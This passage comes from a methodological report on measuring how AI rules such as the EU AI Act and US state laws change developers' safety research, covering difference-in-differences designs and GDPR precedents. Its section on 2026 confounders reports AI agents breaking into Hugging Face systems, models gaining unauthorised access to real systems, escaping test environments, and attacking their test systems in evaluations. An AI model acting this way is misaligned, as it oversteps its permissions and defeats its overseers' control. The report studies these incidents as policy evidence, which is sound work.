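Each of these designs requires at least one unbound developer that the rule does not affect. Suppose the rule adds 2 papers at all 8 unbound developers, regardless of their links. Close and distant developers then grow by the same amount, and the regression includes the 2 extra papers in the common change $\phi_t$. The estimated spillover is therefore zero, and the estimated effect on bound developers is 7 rather than the true 9.

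If the rule adds 3 papers at close developers and 1 at distant ones, the comparison removes only part of the error. It gives an estimated effect of 8 papers per bound developer and 40 in total, while the true values are 9 and 52.

Some spillovers in AI probably reach all developers, whether or not they have links to a bound one. If bound developers raise the salaries of safety researchers, every employer may have to pay more, including one that has never lost a researcher to them. A new method on a public website is available to everyone. Links are more likely to distinguish affected from unaffected developers when the spillover comes from particular customers or staff moves.

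Economists sometimes deal with spillovers by merging neighbouring areas into larger regions, so that most of the effects stay within a region. The estimate then combines the effects on units the rule binds and units it doesn't, which might be what a legislature wants to know. But AI developers share an international market for researchers and methods, so merging all the developers the rule might affect could leave none for comparison.

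### Do developers keep separate safety practices for the EU?

Available evidence suggests that large developers use some of the same policies across jurisdictions. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a framework for SB 53 thirteen days before the law took effect. Anthropic says the same document serves "other regulatory requirements", and Future of Life Institute reports that its incident procedures cover both California's law and the EU AI Act. Anthropic keeps its voluntary safety policy separate, so it divides its policies by whether the law requires them rather than by jurisdiction.

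OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before EU enforcement powers began, says the company has strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency in line with the EU framework. This is the company's own account of its policies, and a common policy isn't evidence that EU law caused more research.

Companies may also have influenced the EU. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the Code's third draft with practices that leading AI companies had already adopted voluntarily. If a company now follows one of the Code's practices worldwide, a researcher should check whether it did so before the Code existed.

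Before the AI Act was final, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) were confident that it would influence rules and companies outside Europe. Crum is more doubtful, arguing that providers can easily offer different AI applications in different countries, especially when the AI is part of a car or a medical device. Customers can also switch models more easily than they can leave a social network, so he expects the AI market to be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. For both reasons, companies would have less need to adopt one standard everywhere.

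Crum also thinks other governments will find the Act hard to copy. Much of it sets out procedures and leaves the standards for later, and it regulates general-purpose models quite differently from high-risk applications. He adds that the Trump administration's opposition to EU digital rules has reduced the Act's global reach.

Other scholars he discusses have different doubts. Engler (2022) expects some companies to separate their EU operations or avoid the requirements. Pagallo points to ambiguities in the Act and the risk that the technology will outpace it, while Gikay (2024) fears that overregulation will drive innovation out of Europe. Almada and Radu (2024) accept that the Act could become a global standard, but object that it relies on product-safety law and may therefore spread weak protection of fundamental rights.

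Crum's argument about separate products is more convincing for applications than for the frontier duties. A developer can fairly easily write separate documents for Europe, but once it has tested a model for severe risks there, it has also tested that model for every other market. The EU's heavier duties also bind only about nine developers, so this part of the market is already concentrated. A de facto Brussels effect therefore seems more likely for evaluations than for paperwork.

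Even if Crum is right, spillovers wouldn't disappear. He expects governments to selectively copy what works elsewhere, which could still bring unbound developers under similar rules. He also wrote in August 2025 that it was too early to measure the Act's influence, so his argument is a prediction and not a finding that spillovers are small.

### What unbound and Chinese developers have adopted

Published safety frameworks have not spread to every leading developer. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found them at five of nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had none. Mistral's lack of a framework is weak evidence about unbound developers, because the EU's heavier duties probably bind it. The three Chinese companies had taken no public position on the EU Code.

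Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed other safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from that round. The December commitments came seven months after the Seoul summit and six months after the EU adopted the AI Act, so their timing can't show which of the two influenced them, if either did.

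Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the framework they promised. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. A study that counted only publications would miss this work.

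The clearest sign that ideas have spread comes from a research laboratory rather than a commercial developer. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework with warning levels and unacceptable risk levels for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. AI Frontiers describes the two organisations' work as building on global best practices. The framework's resemblance to the leading American ones is consistent with the published-methods channel, but most of those came out before any mandate required them, so the laboratory could have used them even if California and the EU had never legislated.

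Chinese developers also have domestic reasons to do safety work. Since 2023, China has required providers of many public-facing generative AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, CAICT rated two of them high risk. If the companies did more testing in response, researchers studying the EU AI Act could mistake the effect of Chinese policy for spillover from the Act.

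Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority of their own. It adds that Chinese regulators remain focused on information security and political content. This suggests that a foreign rule would have little effect on Chinese developers it doesn't bind, so they would be useful as the distant group. But parallel trends are least believable for them because they face different regulations and incentives.

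South Korea poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Naver revised its safety framework in 2026, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January of that year. A researcher would have to rule out a response to the domestic law before calling the revision a spillover from California's law or the EU's.

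## Separate the rule from other shocks to the same developers

Developers bound by AI rules had other reasons to do more safety work in 2026. The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Seventeen days earlier, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI (2026) soon linked the attack to models it had been evaluating. If an incident like this raises safety output mainly at bound developers, the parallel-trends assumption fails and the difference-in-differences estimate includes that increase in the rule's effect.

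### What else happened in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event | Developers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic starts a company-wide security effort | Anthropic |
| June | The US government puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Anthropic |
| 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI links it to its own models | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports that its models gained unauthorised access to real systems | Anthropic |
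| 2 August | EU enforcement powers begin | Developers bound by the EU's duties |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has slowed some training | OpenAI |
| Late August | The EU sends its first information requests | Developers of advanced models, and over 30 others on copyright |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (for xAI) |

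OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on models the company planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to more secure computing systems first, while many other projects waited. This would have shifted its research towards safety for a time even if the EU had gained no new powers.

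Anthropic paused some cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments too. It also reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training to safeguards. These moves were part of an effort that began in early April, before the July incidents, and most teams had met its goals by early summer. Anthropic attributes the effort to its models' growing abilities and its own heavy use of AI agents. A study of safety staff that counted these people and used April to June 2026 as its baseline would have an unusually high baseline and underestimate the effect of enforcement.

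The White House accord is even harder to separate from the rules, because all five developers that the state laws very likely bind have signed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes voluntary promises of internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. New York's law takes effect between those two dates. Illinois will require audits only from 2028, so in a study of that requirement, the largest developers would already have auditors before it began.

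Other American policies affected the same companies. The June export controls effectively took Anthropic's two models off the market, according to Fortune (2026), until the company had worked with the government to strengthen security. In August the White House declined to publish the framework it would use to evaluate models, so researchers can't check which safety work it might have encouraged. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The investigation could make them more careful about safety, but also more cautious about publishing safety findings.

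Even with a developer's records, researchers would find it difficult to assign each piece of safety work to one of these causes. Anthropic reports that the core requirements of its voluntary commitments overlap considerably, so one evaluation could satisfy several of them as well as a law.

Precise dates help a little. Developers had known since 2024 when the EU's powers would begin, whereas the Hugging Face attack was a surprise. A sudden rise in safety job postings in late July would therefore suggest that developers were responding to the attack. Papers take months to write, so publication dates can't separate the effects of two events 17 days apart.

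The incidents and the enforcement may also have influenced each other. The law fixed the start date in advance, but the Commission chose what to ask. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission sent its requests after the summer's incidents and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other concerned copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries, so it would be a mistake to treat all recipients as under safety scrutiny. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August and Mätzler to 24 August, but the difference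 matters only for weekly data.

The threat of a fine may also have made developers respond more strongly to the incidents. If so, part of the response required both the rule and the incidents, and no calculation can divide that part between them.

A study of the EU's August 2025 duties or California's SB 53 can avoid most of these events by using data only up to June 2026, although this leaves just six months under SB 53. A study of the EU's enforcement powers cannot do this. The EU began enforcement with a 36-person team (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers may have doubted how much such a small team could check, which is another reason to be cautious about a large estimate for enforcement.

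### Slower changes at the largest developers

Some confounders build up over years. For example, if the largest developers grow faster in revenue and staff, their safety teams would probably expand with or without a rule.

AI research tools could have a similar effect. One post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* suggests that automating some alignment research is "already practical", and another introduces an agent for automated safety training. In another experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude develop methods for reducing alignment failures. The results were encouraging, but the failures were narrower than those in real products. Leading developers can use their best models before anyone else, so these tools may raise output first at the developers bound by the rule. The gain may also differ by topic, because an AI agent can improve a method much faster when an automatic test shows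 whether the method worked.

Public funding that accompanies regulation could bias the estimate in either direction. If a government passes a mandate and also gives grants to universities and small companies that the mandate doesn't bind, their output rises and the estimate is too low. Grants to bound developers would make it too high. A researcher should record who received the money and for which topics. If the mandate and the funding always come together, the study can estimate only their combined effect.

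### The triple difference

A triple difference adds a comparison with another kind of research at the same developers. The EU's Code of Practice makes this possible because it names specific severe risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation.

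The invented example's papers can be divided between these named risks and all other safety topics:

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bound developers, named risks | 12 | 22 | +10 |
| 4 bound developers, other risks | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| 8 unbound developers, named risks | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| 8 unbound developers, other risks | 5 | 7 | +2 |

At bound developers, research on named risks grew by 8 papers more than research on other risks. At unbound developers, it grew by 1 paper more. The triple difference is

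$$(10 - 2) - (3 - 2) = 7.$$

It also equals the ordinary estimate for named risks (10 − 3 = 7) minus the estimate for other risks (2 − 2 = 0).

With topics labelled $j$, the regression is

$$Y_{ijt} = \alpha_{ij} + \lambda_{it} + \phi_{jt} + \beta\,(D_i \times \text{Named}_j \times \text{Post}_t) + \epsilon_{ijt}.$$

The term $\lambda_{it}$ absorbs anything that adds the same number of papers to both topics at one developer, such as a larger budget split equally between them. The term $\phi_{jt}$ absorbs changes within a topic that are common to all developers, such as those from a new public method for testing cyber abilities. Neither term absorbs a shock that mainly raises research on named risks at bound developers.

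The triple difference assumes that, without the rule, the gap in paper counts between bound and unbound developers would have changed by the same amount for both topics. If faster hiring would have added 3 papers on each topic at every bound developer even without the rule, the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate for named risks would be 3 papers too high, but the triple difference would be correct.

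Growth rarely adds the same number of papers everywhere, though. Suppose every developer's output would have risen by 50 percent on both topics without the rule. Bound developers would have added 6 papers on named risks and 4 on others, because they started with more papers on named risks. Unbound developers would have added 2.5 on each. The triple difference would be (6 − 4) − (2.5 − 2.5) = 2, even if the rule had no effect.

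A version in percentages avoids that error. Research on named risks grew by a factor of 1.6 at unbound developers. Research on other risks grew by a factor of 1.25 at bound developers and 1.4 at unbound ones. Without the rule, a bound developer would then have published

$$12 \times 1.6 \times \frac{1.25}{1.4} \approx 17.1$$

papers on named risks, so the effect is 4.9 papers rather than 7.

Dividing papers by topic still leaves only 4 bound developers, and precision depends on how the two topics move together. If each developer's total change has a standard deviation of 6 papers and its two topics vary independently, the standard error remains 3.7 papers. If the topics have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a good year for hiring helps both, the standard error falls to about 2.1. If the correlation is −0.5 because work on one topic takes staff from the other, it rises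 to about 6.4.

### When the incident and the rule affect the same research

The July incidents involved cyber abilities and models acting outside their limits, two of the risks named in the Code. OpenAI took difficult tasks from the evaluation involved in the attack and used them to build a new test, which checks whether a model attacks the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests, while the newer Astra never did. Anthropic added evaluations that target the behaviour seen in its own incidents. A researcher counting evaluations would record these additions as new work on named risks at bound developers, just after EU enforcement began.

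Suppose an incident added 4 papers on named risks at each bound developer and 1 at each unbound one, and none on other risks. The triple difference would still be 7, but the rule would account for only 4 of those papers and the incident for the other 3. The bias could be downward at first. Anthropic paused cyber evaluations and OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to cyber projects, so research on a named risk may have fallen for several weeks before it rose.

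The accord has the same problem. Its controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from gaining unintended access to systems. These controls overlap with three of the four named risks.

Separating the four risks helps more than combining them:

| Research topic | Named in the Code | Close to the July incidents | Covered by the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
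| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Yes | No | Chemical and biological |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | Not explicitly |

If the Code caused the increase, research on manipulation should probably rise too. If nearly all the increase is in cyber abilities and loss of control, the incidents are a more likely explanation. This comparison isn't conclusive, for two reasons. A rule that requires developers to assess severe risks may produce the most research where their models are becoming most dangerous, which in 2026 was cyber. And the 4 bound developers would publish only a few papers on manipulation.

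### When papers move between topics

The triple difference subtracts any effect on the comparison topic. If $\tau_n$ and $\tau_o$ are the rule's effects on named and other risks, and the identifying assumption holds, then

$$\text{triple difference} = \tau_n - \tau_o.$$

If a developer drops a paper on privacy to write one on cyberattacks, $\tau_o$ falls by 1 and $\tau_n$ rises by 1. The triple difference rises by 2, although the developer has published no more safety research. A rule that moved 3.5 papers from other risks to named ones at each bound developer would give an estimate of 7 without adding any research. This could have happened in the example even though the estimate for other risks is zero. General growth might have given bound developers 3.5 extra papers on named risks and 3.5 on other risks, and the move would then have cancelled the gain for other risks.

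Presenting a general robustness paper as one about cyberattacks has the same effect. Reading the papers by hand would detect this relabelling but not a real move between topics. A study should therefore report the change in total safety output next to the triple difference, and describe the triple difference as an effect on the mix of topics unless there is good evidence that $\tau_o$ is zero.

The Code could also increase research on other risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must identify wider risks, including threats to public health, fundamental rights and democratic processes. If this added 2 papers on other risks at each bound developer, the triple difference would understate the effect on named risks by 2 papers per developer. Topics well outside the Code's wider list would be a better comparison, but few kinds of safety research fall well outside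 it.

Much safety research isn't specific to one risk. Most of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about human feedback or interpretability, which developers can apply to almost any risk. Depending on how broadly the study defines "loss of control", the category could include most of these papers or almost none. Researchers should write down the classification rules before they compare the groups, and they should also report an estimate that excludes these general methods.

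### Placebo tests and leaving developers out

**A placebo outcome** is something the rule shouldn't affect but a confounder would. The number of capability researchers is a good placebo for detecting company growth. If it rises as much as the number of safety researchers at bound developers, relative to unbound ones, company growth probably explains much of the estimate. Counting completed studies instead of staff can also reveal the effect of AI tools that increase all kinds of research. The check can't reveal the effect of an incident or a grant that affects only the named risks. Capability research also becomes a poor placebo after July 2026, because the incidents led developers to pause some of it.

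Research on other risks can also serve as a placebo outcome. In the example, both groups added 2 papers on other risks, so the placebo test passes when the outcome is the number of papers. But this research grew by 25 percent at bound developers and 40 percent at unbound ones, which might mean that bound developers were moving staff away from it.

**A placebo date** is an earlier date on which no rule took effect. The researcher repeats the analysis as if the rule had started then, using only data from before the real rule. In the three-year version of the example, a placebo date in the year before the rule took effect gives an "effect" of 6 papers, which could come from faster growth, better research tools or early preparation. Even a result of zero wouldn't rule out the July attack as an explanation, because a 2026 event can't affect data from earlier years.

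**Leaving out one developer at a time** shows whether the estimate depends on a single company. The four bound developers in the permutation example changed their output by 20, 14, 9 and 5 papers. Without the first, the estimate falls from 7 to 4.3. Without the last, it rises to 9.3. Removing any one of the 8 unbound developers matters less because there are more of them, and gives estimates between 6 and 8.4.

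This check can reveal an event at one company, such as Anthropic's security effort in April or a grant to one unbound developer. It is less useful when several bound developers have incidents at once, because removing one leaves the others in the average. If the incidents were at the developers with changes of 20 and 14, leaving out both would reduce the estimate to 2 papers. The researcher must use the record of incidents to choose which companies to leave out, since removing the two largest increases will always lower the estimate.

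For the real developers, this would mean leaving out at least OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had also seen models escape test environments, so a strict version would leave only Google and xAI of the five developers that the state laws very likely bind. The incidents may have affected even those two. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had changed how the AI laboratories think about scaling safely, and leaving out individual companies can't remove a shock that reached all of them.

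## Judge the existing studies of privacy law, emissions trading and the EU AI Act

No published study appears to have estimated how an AI rule changes safety research output. The closest evidence comes from studies of rules on personal data and carbon emissions, and from a few early studies of the AI Act that count patents, start-ups or medical devices. These studies give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect, but a study of AI developers could easily repeat several of their mistakes.

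### Privacy law and the direction of AI research

The closest precedent is a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) asked whether the GDPR pushed inventors towards kinds of AI that need less data. They classified AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the technology uses. According to *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein's review of research on the law, the data-intensive group is deep learning. The data-saving group includes rule-based systems, Bayesian methods and synthetic data.

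Frey and colleagues compared patent applicants more exposed to EU markets with those less exposed. After the GDPR, the more exposed applicants filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, a blog post that quotes the paper, reports a shift of about 1 percent for exposed applicants overall. For those based in the EU, data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5. Martin and von Grafenstein add that total AI patenting by EU firms fell by 1.1 percent after 2018. Neither account gives standard errors, so these figures may be less precise than they look.

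If the percentage points are shares of each applicant's AI patents, the rise and the fall are almost the same finding, because a larger share for one kind leaves a smaller share for the other. A higher share also doesn't prove that inventors did more data-saving research. In an invented example, EU applicants file 1,000 AI patents, 300 of them data-saving. If the total falls by 1.1 percent to 989 and the data-saving share rises from 30 to 31.6 percent, they file about 313 data-saving patents. But if the total falls by more than about 5 percent, the same rise in the share means fewer data-saving patents than before.

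VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025), a column on the same research, reports that EU-based firms drove the shift. A costly European law would have that effect, but so would anything else that moved European inventors away from data-intensive AI. The comparison group was also changing. The blog post reports that Chinese patenting surged, especially by universities and government institutions, and that China dominates data-intensive AI. Unless the regression fully accounts for that surge, part of Europe's apparent move towards data-saving methods could reflect China's move towards data-intensive ones.

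The GDPR was costly enough to change what companies did. Frey and Presidente estimate in *The GDPR effect* that it cut profits by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent at companies targeting EU markets. A shift of about 1.5 points in the mix of patents is a modest response to a cost that large.

### Three more estimates of the same law

Three other studies used difference-in-differences to examine the GDPR's effect on AI patents or on firms' use of data and computation. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) compared whole countries. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, compared five countries in more detail. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a cloud-computing provider.

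| Study | Treated group | Comparison group | Dates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Patent applicants more exposed to EU markets | Less exposed applicants | 2010–2021; law applies from 2018 | For EU-based applicants, +1.6 points data-saving and −1.5 points data-intensive |
| Yoon and colleagues | Countries the GDPR affects | Other countries | Before and after the law's announcement | Fewer AI patents |
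| Rydfors | Sweden, Germany, Netherlands | Canada, Israel | 2011–2021 | No significant effect on the number or mix of AI patents |
| Demirer and colleagues | EU firms operating only domestically | Similar US firms | 2015–2021; law applies from May 2018 | Storage −25.7% and computation −15.4% after two years |

Yoon and colleagues start from the announcement, so their baseline excludes early responses to the law. But parallel trends between countries are hard to believe. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) describes AI patenting between 2010 and 2023 as increasingly dominated by the United States and China. If those two countries would have pulled ahead without the GDPR, comparing countries wrongly counts some of their lead as an effect of the law.

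Yoon and colleagues also tested whether national culture changed the effect. They report a weaker effect in countries that score higher on individualism, masculinity and indulgence, and a stronger one in countries that score higher on uncertainty avoidance, power distance and long-term orientation. These six results are less independent than they look. The paper cites research suggesting that the six scores reduce to three, with individualism roughly the opposite of power distance, and indulgence roughly the opposite of long-term orientation.

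The Lund thesis has the opposite result, but five countries are too few to provide much evidence of no effect. There are only 10 ways to choose 3 countries out of 5, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, however large the effect. The thesis's finding is also compatible with a fall of 1.1 percent.

Demirer and colleagues have much better data, with monthly records of storage and computation for tens of thousands of firms. But their percentages are gaps relative to American firms, and European use of the cloud was still growing. Martin and von Grafenstein note that European demand for cloud services quadrupled between the second quarters of 2018 and 2022. If storage had doubled from 100 units to 200 at American firms, a gap of 25.7 percent would mean that it had risen from 100 to about 149 at European firms.

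Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that the GDPR caused the gap. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, and AI uses a lot of cloud computing. They also point out that the gap was largest among manufacturers, at 40 percent for storage and 32 percent for computation, even though manufacturers probably use less personal data than software or service companies. That is a good reason to suspect another cause, but the AI boom doesn't explain the pattern well either, since it should also have affected software companies most.

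Demirer and colleagues found similar results when they excluded firms that used several cloud providers, when they looked only at start-ups, and when they left out firms using web services. They also ruled out different trends in cloud prices. None of these checks would detect a faster AI boom in America.

### Why the results differ

The findings of these studies conflict less than they first appear to. Companies can slightly change the kinds of AI they patent while patenting slightly less overall, and a study of five countries could easily miss both changes. The cloud estimates are much larger, but they measure data and computation, which firms can cut within months, whereas inventions depend on research that may have started years earlier.

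The studies also use different comparison groups, so they estimate different effects. Frey and colleagues compare degrees of exposure, so they can't detect a response that every applicant shares. Yoon and colleagues compare countries, which helps if a law affects everyone in a country but works badly for companies that operate in several countries. For example, an American company with a laboratory in Germany could respond to the GDPR in both places.

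Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding multinational companies. A study of the AI Act could not do the same, because all nine developers likely to have the EU's systemic-risk duties operate internationally. Only one of them, Mistral AI, is European, so a simple comparison of the EU with the United States would count the other eight as not bound by the Act.

### Did a privacy law produce more privacy research?

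Data-saving AI lets companies avoid some of the GDPR's costs, whereas a safety mandate requires developers to do safety work. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether the GDPR led to more research on protecting privacy.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, counted applications to the European Patent Office for computer security and cryptography, which include most privacy technology. Between 2015–2017 and 2019–2022, applications from the EU grew by 22.6 percent and those from the United States by 47.4 percent. On that measure, EU growth was about 25 percentage points lower than US growth after the EU passed a privacy law.

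The result reversed when Tomić and Dragičević kept only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. Such applications grew by 70.9 percent in the EU and 44.2 percent in the United States. They conclude that the law discouraged low-value patents while more valuable research continued, but their filter probably measures international cooperation as much as quality. They also compared the EU with a synthetic control made from the United States and Japan, and estimated an effect of −4.6 percentage points on the privacy-technology share (p = 0.25).

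Martin and von Grafenstein cite other research in which the GDPR increased research and patents on compliance technology but did not change the total number of patents. They also describe how the law led to a new privacy-compliance software industry, much of it in America. If AI mandates had a similar effect, some of the new safety research would come from independent evaluators and software suppliers. A study that counted only the output of developers bound by the mandates would miss it.

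Compliance work can also look like innovation. In German survey data up to 2020, the GDPR did not reduce firms' total output of new products and processes. Sales from products that were new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8 percent, and sales from entirely new products fell by 0.9 percent. The law may have prompted firms to improve their existing products, but Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that firms may simply have changed those products to comply, in ways that customers did not value. A count of AI evaluations could similarly overstate safety research if developers wrote up routine legal checks as research.

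### Apps and clinical trials

Research on apps shows how easily an unrelated event can look like the effect of a law. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store left around 2018 and that half as many new apps arrived, and they attributed both changes to the GDPR. Critics cited by Martin and von Grafenstein point out that Google changed its review process and purged low-quality apps at about the same time. Apple's store, where the GDPR also applied, had no comparable wave of exits.

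Studies of clinical trials show why a good comparison group matters. One study, criticised by Martin and von Grafenstein, fitted a single trend to trial numbers from 2011 to May 2018 and compared later numbers with that trend. It grouped EU countries with non-EU countries whose privacy protection the EU considers adequate. Trials fell in those non-EU countries but only levelled off in the EU, which is not what you would expect if the GDPR caused the fall. The study also didn't account for Covid.

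A later study measured exposure by how heavily each pharmaceutical company had relied on EU trial sites before the GDPR. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), more exposed companies started fewer trials, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites. This design is better because it fixes exposure before the law. But Covid would bias this estimate too if it disrupted European sites more than others.

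National rules can affect research separately from EU rules. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a Finnish study in which the GDPR did not reduce research using medical registries, but a 2020 Finnish law on reusing health data did. A study that treated the two laws as one would have attributed the national law's effect to the GDPR.

### Emissions trading and the search for a similar threshold

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations and factories to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Calel and Dechezleprêtre asked whether the system led companies to invent more low-carbon technology. Coverage depends on the size of each installation, not the size of the company that owns it, so they could match regulated companies with similar unregulated ones.

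Suppose one company burns fuel at a single site with a capacity of 30 megawatts, and another has two sites of 15 megawatts each. Their total capacity is the same, but the emissions trading system covers only the first company because its threshold is 20 megawatts per site. If the companies also had similar patent records before 2005, the second is a believable guide to what the first would have done without the system.

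Calel and Dechezleprêtre estimated that the EU emissions trading system increased low-carbon patenting by regulated companies by up to 10 percent, without reducing their other patents. They found no sign that it changed patenting at unregulated companies. Because regulated companies file only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, the increase for Europe as a whole was about 1 percent. The main weakness is that very large power companies have no unregulated equivalents to be matched with, so the results are least informative about the biggest emitters. Tomić and Dragičević add that governments combined emissions trading with subsidies for clean technology, which makes it harder to attribute all of the change to the permits.

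Compute thresholds for AI are partly similar because they apply to individual models. One developer might train a single model with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and another three models with $4 \times 10^{25}$ each. Both use the same total computation, but the American state laws cover only the first developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could turn out to be like the second, with as much money as the covered developers but no model above the threshold.

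AI regulation differs from emissions trading in two large ways. First, companies had built most of their boilers and furnaces long before the carbon market existed, whereas a developer chooses the size of its largest model every year or so. That choice reflects the developer's ambition, which probably also affects how much it spends on safety. Second, emissions trading covers thousands of companies, so a study can discard those without a good match, but discarding two of the five developers that the state laws very likely bind would leave only three.

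A lower threshold would have more companies on each side of it. The European Commission's guidelines use $10^{23}$ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose and therefore subject to the AI Act's basic duties. Many more developers train models with about that much compute, but the basic duties require little safety work. The Act's duties on high-risk systems will also cover many companies. When those duties begin to apply, researchers could match suppliers of covered systems with suppliers of similar uncovered ones, though few of these suppliers do frontier safety research.

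### The first studies of the AI Act

Early studies of the AI Act date its effect from 21 April 2021, when the Commission proposed it. They cover patents, start-ups and medical devices that use AI. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) covers the medical devices.

| Outcome | Comparison | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in core AI patents | EU and US | Average of 2016–2020, then 2021 | EU 19.3 points faster |
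| Core AI patents as a share | EU and a synthetic control | One year after the proposal | +3.8 points, p = 0.583 |
| AI start-ups founded | EU and US | 2005–2023 | Fewer in the EU after the proposal |
| Approvals, patents and funding for AI medical devices | EU before and after, and other countries | Six years around the proposal | No sustained significant change, except in one dataset |

None of these results can show how the Act's duties on general-purpose models affected research, because the 2021 proposal did not contain those duties. At best, the studies measure how companies responded to the prospect of regulation.

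**The patent results** come from Tomić and Dragičević, who counted patent applications for neural networks, knowledge systems and machine learning. Applications from the EU were 97.9 percent higher in 2021 than their average for the previous five years, and American ones were 78.6 percent higher, a difference of 19.3 percentage points. Applications from the rest of the world grew by 102.3 percent, slightly more than those from the EU.

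This gap could have arisen without any change in 2021. If EU applications had grown by 28 percent every year since 2016 and American ones by 23 percent, the same calculation would give a gap of about 19 points. Inventors also had only eight months of 2021 to respond to the proposal, and much of the research behind that year's patents must have started earlier.

Another difficulty is that the European Patent Office data count American inventions only when their owners want protection in Europe. If the proposal made some American companies less interested in selling AI there, they could have filed fewer European applications without doing less research, and the EU would have seemed to pull ahead.

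The synthetic control supports a more cautious conclusion. It gives the United States half the weight and divides the rest among the UK, South Korea and Switzerland. Tomić and Dragičević tested the estimate of 3.8 points by repeating the calculation for each of the 11 comparison countries. The EU's result ranked seventh of the 12, which gives a p-value of 0.583. With only 12 possible ranks, no effect could have been significant at the 5 percent level. The typical error before 2021 was 0.050. If that means 5 percentage points, the gap after the proposal was smaller than the usual gap before it. Tomić and Dragičević accept that they can't make stronger claims with only one year of later data.

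They put more weight on the fact that the number of EU patents never fell after any of the three sets of rules they studied. That is a weak test for AI, where applications were growing by more than 20 percent a year, because a rule could halve that growth and the number of patents would still rise.

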